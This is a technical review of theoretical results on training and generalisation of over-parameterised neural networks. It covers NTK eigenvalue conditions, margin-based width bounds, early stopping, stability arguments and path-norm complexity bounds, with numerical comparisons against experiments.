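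Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, object to convergence rates that rely on λ₀. They average the loss over the examples, which divides the kernel matrix by n, and prove that the smallest eigenvalue of H/n tends to zero as n grows. This also follows from the fact that the eigenvalues of H average ½, so λ₀ is at most ½ and λ₀/n is at most 1/(2n). With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 1, the guaranteed reduction in the error is then at most 0.005 per cent per step.

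The test bound contains λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue, which also shrinks when inputs lie close together. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) proves that, if no two inputs are closer than δ′, λ₀ is at least of order δ′², up to a factor that depends on the dimension and on log(1/δ′). It also proves that λ₀ is at most of the order of the distance between the closest pair. For 10,000 random points on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 0.0003 apart, and λ₀ is at most about 0.00005. Width conditions that contain 1/λ₀⁴ then include a factor above 10¹⁷. In high dimensions random points are far apart and the problem is milder, but near-duplicate images cause the same problem. Later work, such as *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), still uses such separation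 conditions.

Su and Yang also note that √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) need not go to zero if the labels are arbitrary. If y is √n times the eigenvector for λ₀, the bound equals √(2/λ₀), which is at least 2 for every n. This is correct, but any valid bound must stay large for labels without structure, since nobody can predict them. The bound does go to zero in the useful case, a fixed target function with finite M.

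Their own analysis replaces λ₀ with a property of the target. As n grows, the eigenvalues of H/n approach those of an operator that depends only on the input distribution. If the target is a combination of the operator's eigenfunctions for its largest few eigenvalues, gradient descent reduces the training error at a rate independent of n until the error is of order 1/√n. Polynomial targets satisfy this condition when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the neurons have biases. For a fixed input dimension, a width of order n log n is enough.

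The constant in the width condition is large, however. It includes the inverse fourth power of an eigenvalue, which is 1/40 for a linear target, a network without biases and inputs spread uniformly on the sphere in ten dimensions. That factor is about 2.6 million. The theorem also covers only the training error.

### The initial output

The formula yᵀH⁻¹y assumes that the network's output starts at zero. With standard normal initial weights, the output at each input is a random number with standard deviation 0.71. Gradient descent has to cancel this output as well as fit the labels, so the distance becomes the square root of (y − u(0))ᵀH⁻¹(y − u(0)), where u(0) is the vector of initial outputs. In the example of two inputs 30° apart, this raises the squared distance by 1.5 on average, to 3.8 for equal labels and 15.9 for opposite ones.

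The small κ in the theorem of Arora and colleagues makes u(0) negligible but requires a wider network. Su and Yang instead use the symmetric initialisation described earlier, which makes the initial output exactly zero. Only half of the neurons are then independent, but the infinite-width kernel is the same.

Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, keep κ constant and use y − u(0) in the bound instead of y. This removes the error term that forced κ to shrink. They also show that the bound still falls like 1/√n if y − u(0) is a sum of the linear and even-power functions above, with constants that do not depend on n. A randomly initialised ReLU network generally does not have this form, so this condition is harder to meet than the original condition, which applied only to y.

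Kim and colleagues' revised formula is useful, but their claimed disproof of the original theorems for small κ fails. They reason that the trained output must stay close to the initial output, which is almost zero, because the weights stay close to their initial values. However, small changes to many weights can together change the output a lot. For two inputs 30° apart with equal labels, a total movement of 1.52 shared by 10,000 neurons is about 0.015 per neuron, yet the effects of these changes add up and raise both outputs from 0 to 1.

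### Noisy labels and early stopping

The weights must move far to fit noisy labels exactly. If each label is g(x) plus independent noise of standard deviation s, the noise alone adds at least 2s²n on average to yᵀH⁻¹y. The bound then stays near or above 2s however much data there is. Stopping gradient descent early limits the movement. If the loss is averaged over examples and the labels have size at most 1, the weights of the linearised network move at most √(ηT) in T steps of size η. For η = 0.2 and T = 100 this is 4.5, whereas they must move at least about 141 to fit 10,000 random labels exactly.

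Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, use early stopping to prove regression rates for deep ReLU networks. They bound the excess risk, which is the population risk minus that of the best possible predictor, g. Two numbers describe the difficulty of the problem:

- **β** measures the smoothness of g relative to the kernel. A value of ½ means that g lies in the kernel's function space, and larger values mean a smoother g.
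- **γ**, between 0 and 1, measures the richness of the kernel's function space. It is small if the eigenvalues of the limiting operator fall quickly. The value 1 is always allowed.

If 2β + γ > 1, gradient descent with a constant learning rate and about n^{1/(2β+γ)} steps reaches an excess risk of order

n^{−2β/(2β+γ)}, up to logarithmic factors.

This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster rate across all problems with the same β and γ. With γ = 1, it is n^{−1/2} for β = ½ and n^{−2/3} for β = 1. The same rate has also been proved for SGD.

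The proof bounds the distance from the network to its linearisation, from there to gradient descent with the finite network's kernel, from there to gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel, and finally to g. Only the first three steps depend on the width m, and their squared errors all shrink like m^{−1/3}. The last step is a result about kernels, and its main terms are (ηT)^γ/n, which grows with training time as the model fits more noise, and (ηT)^{−2β}, which shrinks as the model fits more of g. These terms are equal when ηT = n^{1/(2β+γ)}, which determines the stopping time.

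The result doesn't require a lower bound on λ₀. Training stops before the model fits the directions with tiny eigenvalues, so the proof never inverts H.

These rates extend an earlier optimal rate for deep networks to other input distributions and degrees of smoothness. According to *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026), Suh and colleagues proved the optimal rate n^{−d/(2d−1)} in 2022, for inputs spread uniformly on the sphere and targets in the kernel's function space. The general formula gives the same rate for β = ½ and γ = (d − 1)/d. Zhou and colleagues' description of their rates as the first minimax-optimal ones for deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent or SGD therefore needs a qualification.

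### Widths in the theorems and in the experiments

The table lists how the required width grows with n, leaving out constants, logarithms of δ, and factors that depend on the depth, the input dimension and λ₀. The regression rows use β = ½ and γ = 1. The last row comes from *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on smooth activations.

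| Result | Width grows like | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, training error at each step | n⁸ | 10³² |
| Cao and Gu, test error after one pass of SGD | n⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| Su and Yang, training error for simple targets | n log n | 92,000 |
| Deep ReLU regression with gradient descent | n^{7.5} | 10³⁰ |
| Deep smooth regression with gradient descent | n^{2.5} | 10¹⁰ |

The first row has an explicit factor of n⁷/κ² and also requires κ to shrink like 1/√n. The smooth case does better mainly because the finite network's kernel approaches its limit at a rate of m^{−1/2}, compared with m^{−1/6} in the ReLU proof. However, the width condition for the smooth case has a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

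These widths are sufficient for the results, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Arora and colleagues found that their measure tracked the test error with 10,000 neurons, and Cao and Gu ran their calculations with at most 2,000 per layer. The theorems do not apply at those sizes, so the agreement is an empirical finding and does not follow from the proofs.

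## Classification with a margin in the gradient features

Under squared loss, gradient descent has to bring every training output to exactly +1 or −1, but a classifier only needs outputs with the correct sign. A margin can therefore replace the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ in the analysis. For two-layer networks, the required width then grows only like a power of log n.

### The NTK margin

Let U be a change in the weights with total length 1. It separates the training set with margin γ if

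y_i ⟨U, φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ γ for every example i.

The NTK margin is the largest γ that any such U reaches. It also equals the length of the shortest convex combination of the signed feature vectors y_i φ(x_i).

The shortest weight change that fits ±1 labels exactly has length √(yᵀH⁻¹y), so scaling it to length 1 gives a margin of 1/√(yᵀH⁻¹y). The NTK margin is at least this large, and therefore at least √(λ₀/n). For two inputs 30° apart, the NTK margin is 0.66 if their labels are equal and 0.26 if they are opposite.

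A positive λ₀ guarantees a positive margin for any labels, but the margin can be positive even when λ₀ is zero. For example, if the training set contains the same image twice with the same label, H has two identical rows, so λ₀ is zero, but the margin is the same as without the duplicate.

*Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki, 2019) introduces the margin assumption and explains why it is enough. The slope of the logistic loss is always negative, so gradient descent pushes every output towards its label, with a strength p_i between 0 and 1. For the linearised network, the gradient is −(1/n) Σ_i p_i y_i φ(x_i), and its length is at least γ times the average p_i. Training therefore cannot stall while some examples still have a substantial loss. Under squared loss, the errors can have any combination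 of signs, so the same argument needs H to be positive definite.

Random labels have a margin of order 1/√n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) state in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* that this margin is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9. That constant is too small, because n orthogonal inputs have margin 1/√(2n) for every choice of labels. Equal weights 1/n and Markov's inequality instead give the bound √(5/n), which is still of order 1/√n.

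Label noise also destroys the margin. Two inputs one degree apart with opposite labels limit it to at most 0.038, regardless of the other data. Ji, Li and Telgarsky, in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, therefore drop the margin assumption for noisy data and prove that gradient descent with early stopping comes arbitrarily close to the best possible risk.

### How far the weights move under logistic loss

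Suppose the initial output is zero and the weights move a distance D along U. In the linearised network, the label times the output is then at least γD for every example, so each loss is at most e^{−γD}. At D = ln(T)/γ, each loss is at most 1/T. For γ = 0.1 and T = 10,000 steps, this distance is about 92.

Gradient descent stays close to this reference point, W*. The slope of the logistic loss is at most 1 and at most the loss itself, so the squared length of the gradient never exceeds the training loss. With a learning rate η of at most 1, each step therefore reduces the squared distance to W* by at least η times the current loss minus 2η times the loss at W*. Summing over T steps shows that the training losses total at most D²/η + 2, so the average loss is of order ln²(T)/(γ²ηT). The weights end at most about 2D from where they started.

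Ji and Telgarsky prove the corresponding result for real two-layer ReLU networks. The random initial output and the switching neurons increase the reference distance to

D = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ,

where ε is the target training loss and δ the failure probability. Their proof also needs a limit on each neuron. Every step moves the weights along U by at least about γη times the average p_i, and the total movement along U is of order D. The averages p_i, summed over all steps, are therefore at most of order D/(γη), and no neuron moves further than R = 4D/(γ√m). Earlier proofs bounded the same sum less carefully and picked up a factor of √T, which made the required width polynomial in 1/ε.

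The required width follows from the switching count for ReLU networks, which limits the change in the output to about √m R² = 16D²/(γ²√m). Ji and Telgarsky require this to be at most a quarter of γD, the margin gained by moving to W*. Solving for m gives

m ≥ 4096 D²/γ⁶.

Since D is of order 1/γ, up to logarithms, the width grows like 1/γ⁸. The width depends on the number of examples only through the logarithm in D.

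### The first rates

For the test error, Ji and Telgarsky assume that the margin holds for almost every input from the distribution, not only for the sample. They apply the contraction bound R√m/√n to the class of networks in which no neuron moves further than R. With R = 4D/(γ√m), the complexity is 4D/(γ√n), and the test error of the best network during training is at most

2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

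One factor of 1/γ in 1/γ² comes from D and the other from the limit on single neurons. For γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 at about 400 million examples, and the theorem then requires a width of 8 × 10¹⁴.

Nitanda and colleagues had obtained the same order 1/√n for smooth activations with a width of about n^{3/4}, apart from logarithms and the dependence on the margin. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, extended the polylogarithmic width to deep networks. As Li and colleagues quote it, their test bound is the smaller of

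4^L L²√m/(γ√n) and L^{3/2}/(γ√n) + L^{11/3}/(m^{1/6}γ^{4/3}).

The last term does not shrink as n grows, so at polylogarithmic width only the expression with 4^L is useful. At a width of 1/γ⁸, that expression is already of order 1/(γ⁵√n).

Ji and Telgarsky also reached 1/(γ²n) for ReLU networks, but only for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. As in the SGD analysis of Cao and Gu, using each example once makes a complexity bound unnecessary. A random quantity between 0 and 1 with mean q has variance at most q, so the sum of the n losses fluctuates less when they are small, and the population total is at most four times the observed total plus 4 ln(1/δ). This argument does not apply to ordinary gradient descent, which reuses every example in every step.

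### Stability instead of complexity

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, obtained the faster rate for gradient descent without measuring the complexity of any class. They used algorithmic stability, which compares two training runs whose data sets differ in one example. If the trained networks are almost the same, no single example has much influence, so the training loss is a good estimate of the population loss.

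For a convex and smooth loss, a small gradient step on the shared examples never increases the distance between the two runs. Only the differing example can increase it, by at most η/n times that example's current loss at each step if the activation function has slope at most 1 and the inputs have length 1. After T steps, the average distance is at most η/n times the sum of the training losses over those steps. That sum is of order D²/η, so the generalisation gap is of order D²/n, or ln²(T)/(γ²n).

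The training loss of a network is not convex in its weights, but Taheri and Thrampoulidis show that for smooth activations its Hessian has no eigenvalue below −β/√m times the training loss, where m is the width and β bounds |σ″|. They call this property self-bounded weak convexity. The loss gets closer to convex as the network gets wider and as the training loss falls, which explains why a width of order D⁴, or log⁴(n)/γ⁴, is enough.

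The constants in this bound are explicit. For a tanh network with zero initial output, γ = 0.1, η = 1 and T = n, the bound on the expected error rate falls below 1 at about 700,000 examples, compared with 400 million for Ji and Telgarsky's bound. The width condition still requires about 8 × 10¹¹ neurons. The bound holds on average over training sets, so some training sets may still lead to a high error rate, and it does not apply to ReLU.

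*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) extends the method to networks with L hidden layers. The test bound becomes e^{O(L)}/(γ²n) and the required width 1/γ^{6L+4}, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on L. The exponent in the width grows with depth because the paper's bound on the Hessian at distance B from initialisation is of order B^{3L}/√m.

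They also show that the gap is at most 2.2/n times the sum of the training losses over all steps, which can be calculated during training. They computed this bound for softplus networks with two hidden layers on two classes of MNIST and FashionMNIST, using 2,000 to 12,000 examples and widths of 250 to 600. The bound stayed non-vacuous and followed the measured test loss closely. But each curve came from a single training set, and they did not check the width condition. For two hidden layers and a reference point at distance 1, that condition requires about 10¹³ neurons, not counting a further constant factor.

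### The faster rate for ReLU networks

Lei and colleagues proved the rate 1/(γ²n) for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent. Their theorem bounds the population loss averaged over the training steps. It holds with high probability and requires a width of order 1/γ⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The improvement over 1/(γ²√n) comes from a better generalisation theorem and a better complexity bound.

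The generalisation theorem, by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), applies to smooth losses. Let r be the Rademacher complexity of the class, in its worst case over samples of size n. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the terms that depend on the largest possible loss, the theorem gives

population risk − training risk ≤ √(training risk) × r + r².

The standard theorem has r alone on the right-hand side. When the training risk is at most of order r², the new bound is of order r², much smaller than r if r is small. The same effect appears with a single fixed classifier. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh examples, its error rate is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, while a bound that doesn't use the observed error rate of zero gives only 0.012. Smoothness matters because a smooth nonnegative loss is nearly flat wherever it is close to zero, so small differences between networks hardly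 change the loss there.

With the contraction bound, r is of order 1/(γ²√n), so r² is of order 1/(γ⁴n). Ji and Telgarsky had already noted this possibility but did not pursue it because of its large constants. The second improvement is the complexity lemma of Lei and colleagues, which treats near and far pairs of neurons and inputs separately. In a sufficiently wide network, it lowers r to order 1/(γ√n) and r² to order 1/(γ²n). For γ = 0.1 and a million examples, ignoring logarithms and constants, the rates 1/(γ²√n), 1/(γ⁴n) and 1/(γ²n) are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001.

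The logarithms are large, however. The theorem of Srebro and colleagues multiplies r² by (log n)³, which is 781 at 10,000 examples. With r = ln(n)/(γ√n), γ = 0.1 and the constant ¼ from Li and colleagues' version, this term alone allows a 100 per cent error rate until n reaches about 70 million.

### Deep ReLU networks

Li and colleagues obtain a bound of L⁶/(γ²n) for ReLU networks with L hidden layers. The factor L⁶ comes mostly from the largest loss that any network in the class can have on any input, which appears in the theorem of Srebro and colleagues. The table of results in Li and colleagues' paper gives the required width as L¹⁶/γ⁸, but their theorem also contains a factor n³d, so the width is polynomial in n, unlike in the two-layer result.

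The symmetric initialisation leaves only the gradient features of the last hidden layer, so the margin is defined in those features alone. If they do not separate the data, the theorem does not apply, even if independent initial weights would have given the lower layers useful features.

The table leaves out logarithms and constants.

| Result | Network and training | Bound on test error or loss | Required width |
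|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, gradient descent | 1/(γ²√n) | 1/γ⁸ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, one pass of SGD | 1/(γ²n) | 1/γ⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU, gradient descent | 4^L L²√m/(γ√n) | L²²/γ⁸ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | two-layer smooth, gradient descent | 1/(γ²n), on average | 1/γ⁴ |
| Taheri and colleagues | deep smooth, gradient descent | e^{O(L)}/(γ²n), on average | 1/γ^{6L+4} |
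| Lei and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, gradient descent | 1/(γ²n) | 1/γ⁸ |
| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU, gradient descent | L⁶/(γ²n) | n³dL¹⁶/γ⁸ |

### Why 1/(γ²n) is nearly the best possible rate

Lei and colleagues call the rate optimal up to logarithms, citing work on linear classifiers by Shamir and by Schliserman and Koren. As an illustration, suppose there are k orthogonal inputs, with k at most n, and each has an independent random label. One input occurs most of the time, and each of the others has probability 1/n. In the infinite-width limit, the margin is 1/√(2k) for every choice of labels.

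A sample of n examples misses any given rare input with probability about 0.37, and on a missed input no method can do better than guessing. The expected error is therefore about ½ × 0.37 × k/n, which equals 0.09/(γ²n). This holds for any learning method, so a faster rate cannot be proved from the margin alone. Particular data sets with the same margin can be much easier.

### The noisy 2-XOR distribution

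The noisy 2-XOR data, which a linear classifier cannot separate, are the standard test case for these theorems. The distribution is uniform over 2^d points. In each point, exactly one of the first two coordinates is zero, and the label depends only on which one. All other coordinates are ±1/√(d−1).

Ji and Telgarsky construct a separating direction from the first two initial weights of each neuron. If the first weight is larger in absolute value, the neuron moves along the first axis, in the direction of that weight's sign. If the second is larger, the neuron moves along the second axis, against that weight's sign. The output sign a_r multiplies the movement in both cases.

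For an input with positive first coordinate, each neuron that is on adds 1/√(d−1) to the sum if its first weight is positive and subtracts the same amount if it is negative. These contributions would cancel if the two kinds of neuron were on equally often, but the input's first coordinate makes neurons with a positive first weight slightly more likely to be on. The difference in probability is of order 1/√d, because d − 2 other coordinates also affect whether a neuron is on. Multiplying this difference by 1/√(d−1) gives a margin of order 1/d.

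This construction gives the margin of at least 1/(60d) mentioned earlier. For large d, the best direction reaches about 0.28/d, which is about 17 times as large. Lei and colleagues use 1/(120d) for networks of finite width, for which their theorem gives a risk of order d²/n. According to Ji and Telgarsky, Wei and colleagues proved in 2018 that any classifier based on the infinite-width tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples for these data, so this rate is tight for such classifiers.

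### Testing the theorem against the experiment

Li and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 128 neurons on these data for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. In one experiment they fixed d = 6 and varied n, and in the other they fixed n = 64 and varied d. They measured the test error over all 2^d points, and it was about 0.15 d²/n in both experiments. They conclude that the results are consistent with their theorem.

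The theorem does not cover the network trained in the experiment. With d = 6 and γ = 1/(120d) = 1/720, the factor 1/γ⁸ in the required width is about 7 × 10²². It is this large mostly because the estimate of the margin is cautious. The kernel formula gives a best margin of 0.074 for d = 6 at infinite width, which reduces 1/γ⁸ to about 10⁹. In the scaling of Li and colleagues, where outputs are √2 times larger, it is 7 × 10⁷. Multiplying this last figure by the factor n³d, which is about 1.6 million at n = 64, gives a required width of about 10¹⁴ neurons before logarithms and constants, compared with 128 in the experiment.

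The value of the bound does not match the measured error either. For d = 6, n = 64 and the best margin, 1/(γ²n) is 2.8, while the measured error was about 0.08. Constants and logarithms would widen the difference. The experiment therefore supports only the scaling with d²/n, and only over a narrow range. At d = 6 there are 64 possible inputs, and a random sample of 64 contains about 63 per cent of them. At n = 64, the fitted formula reaches one half, the error rate of guessing, at d ≈ 15.

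The network may still behave as the theory describes, since the proofs give only sufficient widths. Ji and Telgarsky's lower bound for these data is far smaller. They consider four points that differ only in the first two coordinates. A random neuron can be active on some of these points and inactive on others only if it starts within about 1/√d of its switching point, so a network with far fewer than √d neurons probably has none that does. All its gradient features are then linear on the four points, and no linear function classifies all four correctly. For d of at least 20, they show that this happens with probability at least ½ if the width is at most √(d−2)/4. At d = 1,000, that excludes only networks with seven neurons or fewer.

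## Bounds by distance from initialisation that do not assume linearity

The widths in these theorems are large mostly because the proofs keep the trained network close to its linearisation. A bound on the complexity of the actual networks within some distance of W(0) does not need this. It holds at every width and for any training method, because it depends only on where the weights end up. The contraction bound R√m/√n already has this property, but a single neuron that moves far raises R for all the others. Several papers have therefore looked for a measure that tolerates uneven movement and does not grow with the width.

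Most of these bounds also let the output weights vary. They apply to networks of the form Σ_r u_r σ(w_r·x) with a limit on the length of u. In f_W, u_r = a_r/√m, so u has length 1.

### What each measure costs in width

In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, Daniely and Granot (2019) credit Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) with pioneering bounds around a fixed reference matrix. Bartlett et al. measure distance from that matrix by adding up the distances that the individual neurons move. If the weights move a Frobenius distance B, spread evenly over m neurons, each neuron moves B/√m and the sum is B√m. For f_W and n examples, the complexity bound is then of order B√m/√n, which is 2 for B = 2 with 10,000 neurons and 10,000 examples.

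Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) set separate limits on each neuron's movement and output weight. Lei and Xie (2026) restate the result in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. If the limits are fixed in advance, the part of the bound that depends on movement is of order B/√n, without the factor √m. But nobody knows the 2m limits before training, and covering all their combinations adds a term of order √m/√n. That term reaches order 1 when there are as many neurons as examples.

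Daniely and Granot instead bound the gap between training and population risk using the number of bits needed to describe a network approximately. Suppose every network in the class can be encoded in a random message of N bits, from which its output at every input can be reconstructed with the correct mean and a variance of at most 1. The gap is then of order √(N/n), up to logarithms. A linear function with weights of length M takes about M² bits, which gives the usual rate M/√n.

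The 2019 paper covers sigmoid networks and a smoothed ReLU. *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (Daniely and Granot, 2022) extends the method to any activation function with bounded slope that acts on each neuron separately. Applying σ to a noisy copy of w_r gives an output with the wrong average, so the sender prepares a series of copies, each with half the variance of the one before, and picks level i with probability 2^{−i}. The sender transmits copies i and i − 1, and the receiver multiplies the difference between their outputs by 2^i, which corrects the average. Copy i takes about 2^i bits but is sent with probability of order 2^{−i}, so every level adds about the same number of bits to the expected message length.

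Each neuron's contribution is proportional to the square of its movement, and these contributions add up to B². The complexity is then of order (B + ‖W(0)‖)/√n, where ‖W(0)‖ is the spectral norm. The width appears explicitly only in logarithms.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) removes even the logarithm of the width when the activation function is smooth, but its bound multiplies B by ‖W(0)‖ instead of adding the two. If the activation function has slope and curvature of at most 1, the bound for f_W is of order (1 + ‖W(0)‖ + 2B(1 + ‖W(0)‖))/√n.

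### Why the size of the initial weights matters

With standard normal initial weights, ‖W(0)‖ is about √m + √d, or 155 for 10,000 neurons and CIFAR-10 images. Bounds that contain ‖W(0)‖ therefore grow with the width m, even though m does not appear in their formulas.

Magen and Shamir show that some dependence on ‖W(0)‖ is necessary for their class. Suppose σ is the identity, W stays fixed at W(0), and u can be any vector of length at most 1. If W(0) is ‖W(0)‖ times the identity matrix, the class contains every linear function with weights of length up to ‖W(0)‖, and the set of these linear functions has complexity of order ‖W(0)‖/√n.

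The dependence comes from the free output weights. Even if the first layer stays at its initial value, varying the output weights gives every combination Σ_r u_r σ(w_r(0)·x), which is the class with last-layer features only. For ReLU and u of length at most 1, the complexity of this class is about √(m/(2n)), or 0.71 for 10,000 neurons and 10,000 examples. When the output weights are fixed, as in f_W, the initial weights add nothing to the complexity.

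Magen and Shamir also consider output weights near a starting vector u(0). They enlarge the allowed set to a ball around zero, arguing that this loosens the bound only slightly. For f_W, however, the larger ball makes the initial weights contribute to the bound again, even if u never moves. Lei and Xie keep a ball around zero because, in networks trained by gradient methods, the output layer's distance from initialisation is about as large as its norm, so measuring from u(0) would improve the bound little.

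### The path norm of the distance from initialisation

Lei and Xie weight each neuron's movement by its own output weight. For a network with one output, their path norm is

P = Σ_r |u_r| ‖w_r − w_r(0)‖.

For f_W, P is the sum used by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, divided by √m. By Cauchy–Schwarz, P is at most B. It equals B if all neurons move equally far, and B/√m if only one neuron moves.

Their theorem covers every activation function with slope at most 1. Let A limit the length of u, let P now be the largest path norm in the class, and let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ. For inputs of length 1,

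R_S ≤ (A/n) √(Σ_r Σ_i σ(w_r(0)·x_i)²) + P ((2 + √5)/√n + c√Λ/n).

The term with A comes from the free output weights, and the term with P comes from movement. The factor c grows like √(log m) and is about 10 for 10,000 neurons and 12 for a million. Λ ranges from n/d, when the inputs point evenly in all directions, to n, when they all coincide.

If W(0) were zero, one could rescale each ReLU neuron's weight vector to length 1 and multiply its output weight by the original length. This does not work for distances from a nonzero W(0), so Lei and Xie use a peeling argument. They subtract the initial network and choose a threshold t = P/(A√m).

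Neurons that moved less than t together contribute at most √5·P/√n. For every other neuron, the proof divides the change in its output by the distance it moved and multiplies its output weight by the same distance. The sum over these neurons is then at most P times the largest correlation between any one neuron's rescaled change and the random signs.

The contraction lemma does not apply directly to the divided change, because the divisor depends on the weights. Lei and Xie therefore group the possible movements into shells within which the distance varies by at most a factor of 2. For each shell, contraction bounds the complexity by 2/√n. About log₂(B/t) shells are enough, and taking the largest value over all shells and neurons produces the term with c.

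They also prove a lower bound for ReLU. Let r₀ be the length of the shortest initial weight vector. If B is at least r₀, the complexity is at least

(B − r₀)A/(4√2·√n) + (A/(2√2·n)) √(Σ_r Σ_i σ(w_r(0)·x_i)²).

This lower bound matches the upper bound for P = AB up to the logarithmic factor. The proof moves one neuron to the origin and then to any desired weights, and gives it the whole output weight A. With standard normal weights, r₀ is roughly √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10 images, so the lower bound does not apply to small movements. It also does not apply to f_W, whose output weights cannot concentrate on one neuron.

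The table applies the bounds to f_W with B = 2, shared evenly, and with 10,000 neurons, 10,000 examples and CIFAR-10 inputs. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Leading terms, multiplied by √n | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, output weights fixed | B√m | 2.0 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | B + ‖W(0)‖ + √m | 2.6 |
| Daniely and Granot | B + ‖W(0)‖ | 1.6 |
| Magen and Shamir, smooth activation | 1 + ‖W(0)‖ + 2B(1 + ‖W(0)‖) | 7.8 |
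| Lei and Xie | P + √(m/2) | 0.73 |
| Lei and Xie, output weights fixed | P | 0.02 |

### What "non-vacuous" means in the experiments

Lei and Xie apply the theorem to all integer limits on B, on the length of u and on P at once, so the final bound contains P + 1 instead of P. For 13,007 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is at least about 0.12, even for a network still at its initialisation.

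The experiments used two-layer ReLU networks trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, with 13,007 images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images. The width ranged from 64 to 262,144 neurons on MNIST and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. Training used SGD in batches of 256 and stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes over MNIST or 50 over CIFAR-10.

The path norm was much smaller when measured from initialisation than from zero, and it hardly changed with width. With all constants included, theirs was the only bound in the comparison that stayed below 1 in every setting. The widest MNIST network had more than 200 million weights. The comparison included the constants of the earlier bounds, except the smoothness constant of Magen and Shamir. It omitted the bound of Daniely and Granot because its constants are hard to track.

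"Non-vacuous" here means the bound on the gap between training and population loss is below 1. A bound on the error rate must also include the training loss. With two classes of similar size, guessing is wrong about half the time, so a bound of 0.8 on the gap would count as non-vacuous without showing that the network beats guessing.

Lei and Xie also state that the term from the initial weights does not grow with the width under Kaiming initialisation, which sets the variance of a layer's weights from its number of inputs or outputs. This is true for a first-layer variance of 2/m. With the other common choice, 2/d, the sum inside the square root grows in proportion to m/d, so the term grows too unless the output weights shrink.

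### Comparison with the linearised bound

For f_W with fixed output weights, only the movement term remains. With 10,000 neurons and 10,000 examples, this term lies between 0.044P and 0.145P, depending on Λ, while the linearised bound B/√(2n) is 0.007B. If all neurons move equally far, as they roughly do near initialisation, P equals B and the linearised bound is 6 to 21 times smaller.

The path norm gives a better bound when few neurons move. If k neurons share the movement equally, P is B√(k/m). The movement term then falls below B/√(2n) when fewer than about 2.5 per cent of the neurons move, or 0.24 per cent in the worst case for Λ.

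For the real network, however, the linearisation error must be added to B/√(2n). If only the total movement is limited, to B = 2, the sum is about 0.25 for a ReLU network with 10,000 neurons, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 for the path norm. For GELU, the error stays below B/√(2n) only if the width is at least about 0.32B²n. With 10,000 examples, that is 320,000 neurons for B = 10 and 8 million for B = 50.

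The path-norm bound holds for any amount of movement, but it soon stops being useful. With 10,000 examples, its movement term, after the doubling in the generalisation theorem, exceeds 1 at a path norm between 3.4 and 11. The contraction bound has a smaller constant and, if all neurons move equally far, reaches 1 only at B = 50. The contraction bound is therefore better for large, even movement, and the path-norm bound is better for very uneven movement.

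### How far trained networks move

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from initialisation in networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the width grew, the distance stayed constant or fell over most widths, and increased slightly, about logarithmically, only for some very wide networks. The distance increased with the share of random labels, and this increase was stronger for larger training sets. This agrees with the formula yᵀH⁻¹y for the linear regime, although these networks were deep and the experiments did not depend on linearisation.

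With clean labels, the distance grew with the number of examples, typically at a rate between n^{0.25} and n^{0.4}. If B grows at these rates, B/√(2n) falls only like n^{−0.25} to n^{−0.1}. When B grows like n^{0.4}, 16 times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of about 1.3.

Bounds for deep networks can do worse, because they multiply several norms that all grow with the training set size n. In a second paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD on one example at a time and stopping when 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^{−0.43}, while the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^{0.4} and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n.

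As a result, two published bounds, one of them by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew at least as fast as n^{0.68}, where n is the training set size. With 16 times as much data, the bounds would grow by a factor of 6.6 while the test error would shrink by a factor of 3.3. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

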